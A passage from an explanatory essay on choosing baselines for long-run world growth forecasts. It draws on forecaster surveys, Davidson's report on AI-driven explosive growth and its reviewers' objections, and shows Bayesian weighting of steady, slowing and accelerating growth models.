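The respondents have little track record on this kind of question. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly in tournaments about world politics, and nobody has a record of forecasting growth several decades ahead in an economy with highly capable AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts of AI progress with results on several tests. The median forecast for a set of open-ended machine learning problems was 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13. On a test of fixing real software problems, forecasters expected 88 percent, and the best result was 80.9 percent. These results support forecasters' judgement of AI progress over one year, but the growth forecasts depend mostly on economic effects that have yet to appear.

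In February 2026, a separate panel of experts answered a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. Beliefs about AI may have changed quickly, or the difference may only reflect who was on the panel. The panel's median growth forecasts for 2050 were only half a percentage point higher than the main survey's, at 3.0 percent unconditionally and 4.0 percent in the rapid scenario.

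The sample may not represent economists well either. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147, or 3 percent, completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Giving more weight to underrepresented regions and levels of experience changed the results little, but weighting cannot correct for differences in opinion between those who answered and those who did not.

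Anchoring is a more serious problem for choosing a baseline. The survey page prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to them. Staying close to past growth is sensible if the future resembles the past, but the choice of baseline depends on whether it will. Many economists also cited the historical record as a reason for their forecasts, so treating the survey and the record as separate arguments for steady growth would count much of the same evidence twice.

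## How to choose among the baselines

Forecasters rely on the same history that the baselines summarise, so we still have to decide which part of that history to extend and how to combine models when none is clearly best.

### The reference-class problem

Every case belongs to many reference classes. An insurer could compare a smoker who runs marathons with other smokers or with other runners, and would get two different life expectancies. Nothing in the mortality tables tells the insurer which comparison to make. Anyone forecasting world growth has the same problem:

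| Period | Record | Default it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Last 60 years | GWP growth fell from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to between 3 and 4 percent | Slowing growth |
| Last 150 years | Frontier output per person grew by about 2 percent a year | Steady growth |
| Last 10,000 years | GWP growth rose from 0.04 percent a year to more than 3 percent | Accelerating growth, or a few jumps |

The rows also measure different things. Someone studying the industrial era can find acceleration in GWP or steady growth in frontier output per person.

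In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and growth, one side cites past accelerations and the other cites steady US growth through the arrival of electricity and computers. Both are right about the past, but the first is describing changes from one era to the next, while the second is describing inventions within a single era.

A compromise is to use all the data but give old observations less weight. Davidson's model does this. It starts from recent growth and predicts how the growth rate will change by the time GWP has risen by 60 percent. It picks this change at random from those that followed similar rises in the past. With a discount factor of 0.9, an observation loses a tenth of its weight each time GWP halves as we go back in time.

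| Discount factor | Weight of 1820 compared with 2000 | Weight of 3000 BCE compared with 2000 | Approximate median date for 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 100 percent | 100 percent | 2083 |
| 0.9 (Davidson's choice) | 53 percent | 23 percent | 2093 |
| 0.8 | 26 percent | 4 percent | 2129 |
| 0.7 | 5 percent | 0.1 percent | 2273 |

Davidson considers factors of 0.8 or lower unreasonable, because they let the last 50 years dominate a much longer forecast. But we cannot determine the right factor from the data, so using the model means choosing a number instead of a reference class. The uncertainty is also large for any given factor. Davidson's choice gives a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth by 2036 and a 15 percent chance that it never happens.

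### What each criterion favours

A good model should predict data that wasn't used to fit it. In recent decades, this test favours models in which growth slows. The additive model has forecast productivity better than the exponential one, and Roodman's equation has overpredicted growth since 1960. Davidson attributes part of that error to the equation's assumption that each random shock is unrelated to the last. Because of this assumption, the equation forecasts an immediate return to its curve even after decades of growth below it. The assumption also makes the forecasts too confident. The equation gives an 80 percent chance that growth will first reach 30 percent between 2034 and 2065.

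Davidson's model starts from actual growth, but this does not solve the problem. In the long record, the growth rate has risen by about 40 percent on average each time GWP doubled. GWP grew by 4.9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and then doubled about 2.2 times by 2019. On the long-run pattern, growth would have reached about 10 percent, but it was less than 4 percent. However, tests on recent data can't show how well a model would forecast a change of era, and a forecast of steady growth made in 1820 would have been badly wrong.

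Steady growth needs only one number, the growth rate, while the accelerating model also needs a scale effect, B, and Hanson's preferred model has eight adjustable numbers. Parsimony therefore seems to favour steady growth, but that model requires B to be exactly zero, and the data cannot rule out values slightly above or below it. If we start with a smooth range of possible values for B, we should think growth will probably speed up or slow down eventually.

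In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Anton Korinek objects that every theory with predictive power, including Newtonian physics, imposes exact conditions. He cares whether the conditions are plausible and fit the evidence. Either way, a weak scale effect would matter little by 2050.

The test Davidson relies on most is whether a model identifies a mechanism that explains past growth and still operates. The accelerating model fails because falling fertility broke its feedback loop, and most steady projections assume their growth rate without offering a mechanism. Semi-endogenous growth, whose mechanism is population growth, does best. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that this mechanism ultimately explains the recent period of steady growth. If so, economic growth should slow as population growth does.

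A 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto may explain how growth could stay steady. In this model, more research would normally make growth accelerate, but a larger market attracts new firms, which spread the research more thinly. The two effects cancel without requiring an exact value for any parameter. Davidson doubts the model because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, although many markets have become more concentrated. It also implies that a ban on new firms would make output infinite in a finite time. The model still slightly raises his expectation of steady growth.

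Korinek is less confident that any single mechanism explains the growth record. He compares the record to the size of living things, which stayed microscopic for billions of years and then grew very quickly up to the dinosaurs. Someone who extended that trend would have expected animals tall enough to reach the moon. Several unrelated processes may have produced the past acceleration in growth, and the steady growth since then may be a coincidence. Korinek would therefore give some weight to steady growth, some to accelerating growth, and significant weight to the possibility that neither pattern lasts.

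Better data is a reason to favour the recent record, but we don't need accurate ancient data to know that growth has sped up. *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, another review of the report, by Benjamin Jones, shows this using the minimum income that people need to survive. Jones puts US income at about 100 times that minimum, which makes the minimum roughly $500 a year. US output per person was about $3,000 in 1870. If it had always grown by 2 percent a year, it would have been below $500 before about 1780, and people would have starved. Growth must therefore have been much slower for most of history, although this argument doesn't show whether it rose smoothly or in jumps.

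The best baseline also depends on how far ahead we are forecasting. Davidson puts more weight on the recent trend for the near future and on the long record for later dates. The years since 1820 contain fewer than three periods as long as the one from now to 2100, which is a small sample for judging how often growth changes. Going back 10,000 years adds many more periods, but most of them come from farming societies. For 2050, slowing growth does slightly better in the tests than steady growth, but the choice between them makes little difference. For 2100, the chance of a major break matters much more than that choice.

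### Davidson's three stances

Davidson divides his confidence among the standard story (growth continues or slows), the explosive growth story, and the ignorance story (we know too little to rule much out). Accepting the ignorance story means spreading probability over very different outcomes. Davidson gives it some weight, but he gives more to the view that a growing population made economic growth accelerate until fertility fell.

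These are his probabilities for growth of world output per person over the rest of the century, published in 2021:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| More than 30 percent a year for over ten years, starting before 2100 | About 30 percent |
| More than 5 percent a year for over 20 years, but no explosive growth | About 8 percent |
| No such increase, and average growth of 1.5 to 5 percent | About 25 percent |
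| No such increase, and average growth below 1.5 percent | About 40 percent |

Davidson's numbers add up to slightly more than 100 percent because he rounded them. He says that on a different day he might put explosive growth at 15 or 60 percent. He is confident only that explosive, steady and slowing growth should each get a probability above 10 percent.

To get his 30 percent probability, he first estimated a 45 percent chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any work that a top employee could do remotely. He chose 2080 because growth might then take decades to reach 30 percent a year. If such AI arrives, he gives an 80 percent chance that it would cause explosive growth barring an unexpected bottleneck, and a 75 percent chance that no such bottleneck would occur. Multiplying the three numbers gives 27 percent. He also allows a 2 percent chance of explosive growth if such AI does not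 arrive in time, for example through biotechnology or an unknown cause, and says that 5 to 10 percent could be reasonable.

The estimate's accuracy depends on these inputs, and the one for AI is the most likely to be out of date. Someone who now puts the chance of such AI by 2080 at 80 percent, and accepts Davidson's other inputs, should put the probability of explosive growth at about 48 percent.

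### What the reviewers objected to

Benjamin Jones considers 30 percent growth "very unlikely", though he does not give a probability. He objects to the argument that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so a tenfold rise to 30 percent has a precedent. If we start from an earlier growth rate of 0.03 percent, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same argument would make 300 percent growth plausible. Jones thinks the reliable fact is that growth rose by about 3 percentage points.

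Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3 percent growth in the same way, because growth had only ever risen by about 0.3 points. He also suggested comparing only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of GWP. His reply is a good reason not to rule out 30 percent growth just because it is unprecedented, but it is only weak evidence that such growth is likely.

Jones's practical objections are stronger. After 25 years of 30 percent growth, people would be about 700 times richer. Businesses would have to replace equipment and infrastructure at an extraordinary pace, while the owners of old equipment and the workers who lost their jobs tried to stop them. Jones thinks growth this fast is more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade.

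Davidson responded with a path that might need less rebuilding. If AI let everyone consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average output per person would rise about a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30 percent growth. Jones answered that many poor countries do not use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that AI would not obviously solve those problems. They also disagreed about how much weak links would limit the gains. Jones calculated that unlimited output in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50 percent, while Davidson's assumptions gave a fourfold rise.

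The unnamed reviewer in *Comments from reviewer* finds explosive growth conceivable for a few decades but doubts that it would last, because people can consume only so much in a lifetime. The reviewer puts the rough upper limit at $4 billion a year per person, based on one year's increase in Bill Gates's wealth. Average output per person would reach that level in about 46 years at 30 percent growth, compared with more than 600 years at 2 percent. Davidson answered that better technology could keep improving what people consume. Either way, the objection is about how long an explosion could last and gives little reason to doubt that one could start.

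Korinek questions whether GWP is the right thing to forecast. Much of what AI systems use, such as energy and server maintenance, counts as an input to other production and does not add to GDP separately. He imagines humans and AIs living on separate islands that trade with each other. The AI economy doubles every year, but the humans buy only a few of its services and pay more and more for energy, so their own GDP rises slowly. One of his central scenarios is an AI takeoff with a fairly stagnant human economy. If he is right, a forecast of ordinary GWP growth could be accurate and still leave out the rapid growth of the AI economy.

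### An example of weighting the models

We can give each baseline a weight and update the weights with evidence, instead of choosing one. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that steady, slowing and accelerating growth start with equal weights, and the evidence is that GWP growth has not sped up since 1960. Under steady growth, random ups and downs should make later growth slower about half the time, so we give this evidence a probability of 0.5. We give it 0.9 under slowing growth and 0.05 under accelerating growth.

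By Bayes' rule, we multiply each model's starting weight by the probability of the evidence under that model, then divide each result by the total so that the new weights add up to 1. Since the starting weights are equal, we can just divide each probability by the sum of the three probabilities, 1.45. The new weights are about 34 percent for steady growth, 62 percent for slowing growth and 3 percent for accelerating growth.

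The table shows how other assumptions change the weights and the forecast. In 2075, GWP is 4.3 times its 2026 level under steady growth of 3 percent and 3.0 times under slowing growth with B at −0.5. Under accelerating growth that starts at 3.5 percent with B at 0.55, GWP is 184 times its 2026 level in 2075 and becomes infinite in 2078.

| Assumptions | Weights: steady, slowing, accelerating (percent) | Mean GWP in 2075 (2026 = 1) | Median GWP in 2075 (2026 = 1) |
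|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 34, 62, 3 | 9.7 | 3.0 |
| Accelerating model gives the evidence 0.25 | 30, 55, 15 | 31 | 3.0 |
| Accelerating model gives the evidence 0.005 | 36, 64, 0.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Steady model gives the evidence 0.9 | 49, 49, 3 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Accelerating model starts with a weight of 60 percent, the others with 20 percent each | 32, 58, 10 | 21 | 3.0 |

With the original numbers, the accelerating-growth model has a weight of only 3 percent but accounts for about two thirds of the mean, because its forecast of GWP is so large. The median would stay the same even if that forecast were a million times today's GWP. From 2078 the mean is infinite for any positive weight on this model, so it is useless as a summary. Reporting the chance of an explosion separately from the forecast for ordinary growth is more informative.

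The example also depends on which evidence we include, so the reference-class problem arises again. Suppose we add the acceleration between 1500 and 1950, and that it had a probability of 0.9 under accelerating growth and 0.01 under each of the other two models. Accelerating growth then gets 76 percent of the weight.

We also left out stepwise growth, and Bayes' rule divides the weight only among the models on the list. Like steady growth, the stepwise model would assign a probability of about 0.5 to seeing no acceleration since 1960. The chance of at least one jump between 1500 and 1950 is about 9 percent if we estimate the rate of jumps per year, or about 41 percent if we estimate it per doubling of GWP. If we use the 9 percent figure, stepwise and accelerating growth each get 43 percent of the weight. If we use the 41 percent figure, stepwise growth gets 78 percent and accelerating growth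 gets 17 percent.

### The two-part baseline

We could also use a two-part baseline, with ordinary growth until AI can replace most human labour and a different model afterwards. This is close to Davidson's view, since he uses semi-endogenous models by default and accelerating ones only if output can once again increase the supply of labour.

The advantage of the two-part baseline is that we use each model only where its mechanism should operate. Slow growth since 1960 is then not evidence against rapid growth after automation, because the condition for rapid growth has not yet been met. The baseline also separates a question about AI from a question about economics, so people can see where they disagree.

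The main objection to forecasting a switch in growth rates is that people would then disagree about its date instead. Suppose GWP grows by 2.5 percent a year before the switch and 10 percent afterwards. By 2075 the economy is 40 times its 2026 size if the switch happens in 2040, 10 times if it happens in 2060, and 3.4 times if it has not happened. Korinek agrees with Davidson that we cannot get the date from growth models. We would need evidence of a gradual change in how easily technology replaces labour, and Korinek saw no clear sign of such a change when he wrote his review.

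The objection is right about the date, but there would still be a dispute if everyone agreed on it. This table gives the chance of explosive growth for different views about AI and about its economic effects:

| Chance of AI that can replace most labour by 2080 | If such AI has a 60 percent chance of causing explosive growth | If it has a 10 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 12 percent | 2 percent |
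| 45 percent | 27 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 54 percent | 9 percent |

Davidson's estimates imply 27 percent. Most of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues would probably choose the last column or something lower, since they expected only modestly faster growth even with very capable AI. For them, an earlier date would make little difference to the forecast.

A two-part baseline can also become impossible to disprove. If AI seems very capable but growth stays at 3 percent, the baseline's defenders can say the switch has not happened yet. They should define the switch in advance, without referring to growth. For example, they could set a share of today's paid tasks that AI must be able to do more cheaply than people, and say how soon afterwards growth should rise. Even then, a few weak links could hold growth back after AI had taken over most tasks.

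### Observations that would favour each baseline

Some of the baselines would take decades to tell apart, but each makes different observations more likely:

| Baseline | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Steady | Frontier output per person keeps growing by about 2 percent a year after research effort stops growing quickly |
| Slowing | Frontier growth falls towards 1 percent a year, and each further percentage gain in productivity takes more research |
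| Accelerating | GWP growth rises by about 46 percent each time GWP doubles, for example from 3.5 to 5.1 percent over the next 17 years or so |
| Stepwise | Growth rises several-fold over a few years or decades, then stays near the new rate |
| Two-part | Growth stays ordinary while people do most of the work, then rises soon after AI meets the agreed definition |

We may get some warning before GWP growth speeds up. Davidson notes that manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution had a noticeable effect on GDP. But many small industries grow quickly for a while without changing the economy, so rapid growth in AI revenue is not enough to show that GWP growth will speed up. Continued rapid growth after AI companies had become a large part of the economy would be stronger evidence.

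The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for whether information technology is about to cause explosive growth, using measures such as productivity, wages and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. In US data up to 2014, five tests gave no sign of this. The other two showed movement so slow that, if the trends continued, explosive growth would begin only around 2100. Davidson took these results as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but they hardly changed his estimate for the second half of the century. Since the data end before the current boom in AI, repeating the tests would be more informative than waiting for a change in GWP.

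Korinek suggests watching whether the economy is getting closer to increasing returns in the inputs that people can accumulate. In practice, this means checking whether companies can expand output by adding machines and software without also adding workers. If they could do this in a growing number of industries, including research, the case that a switch is approaching would be stronger, even if GWP were still growing by 3 percent a year.
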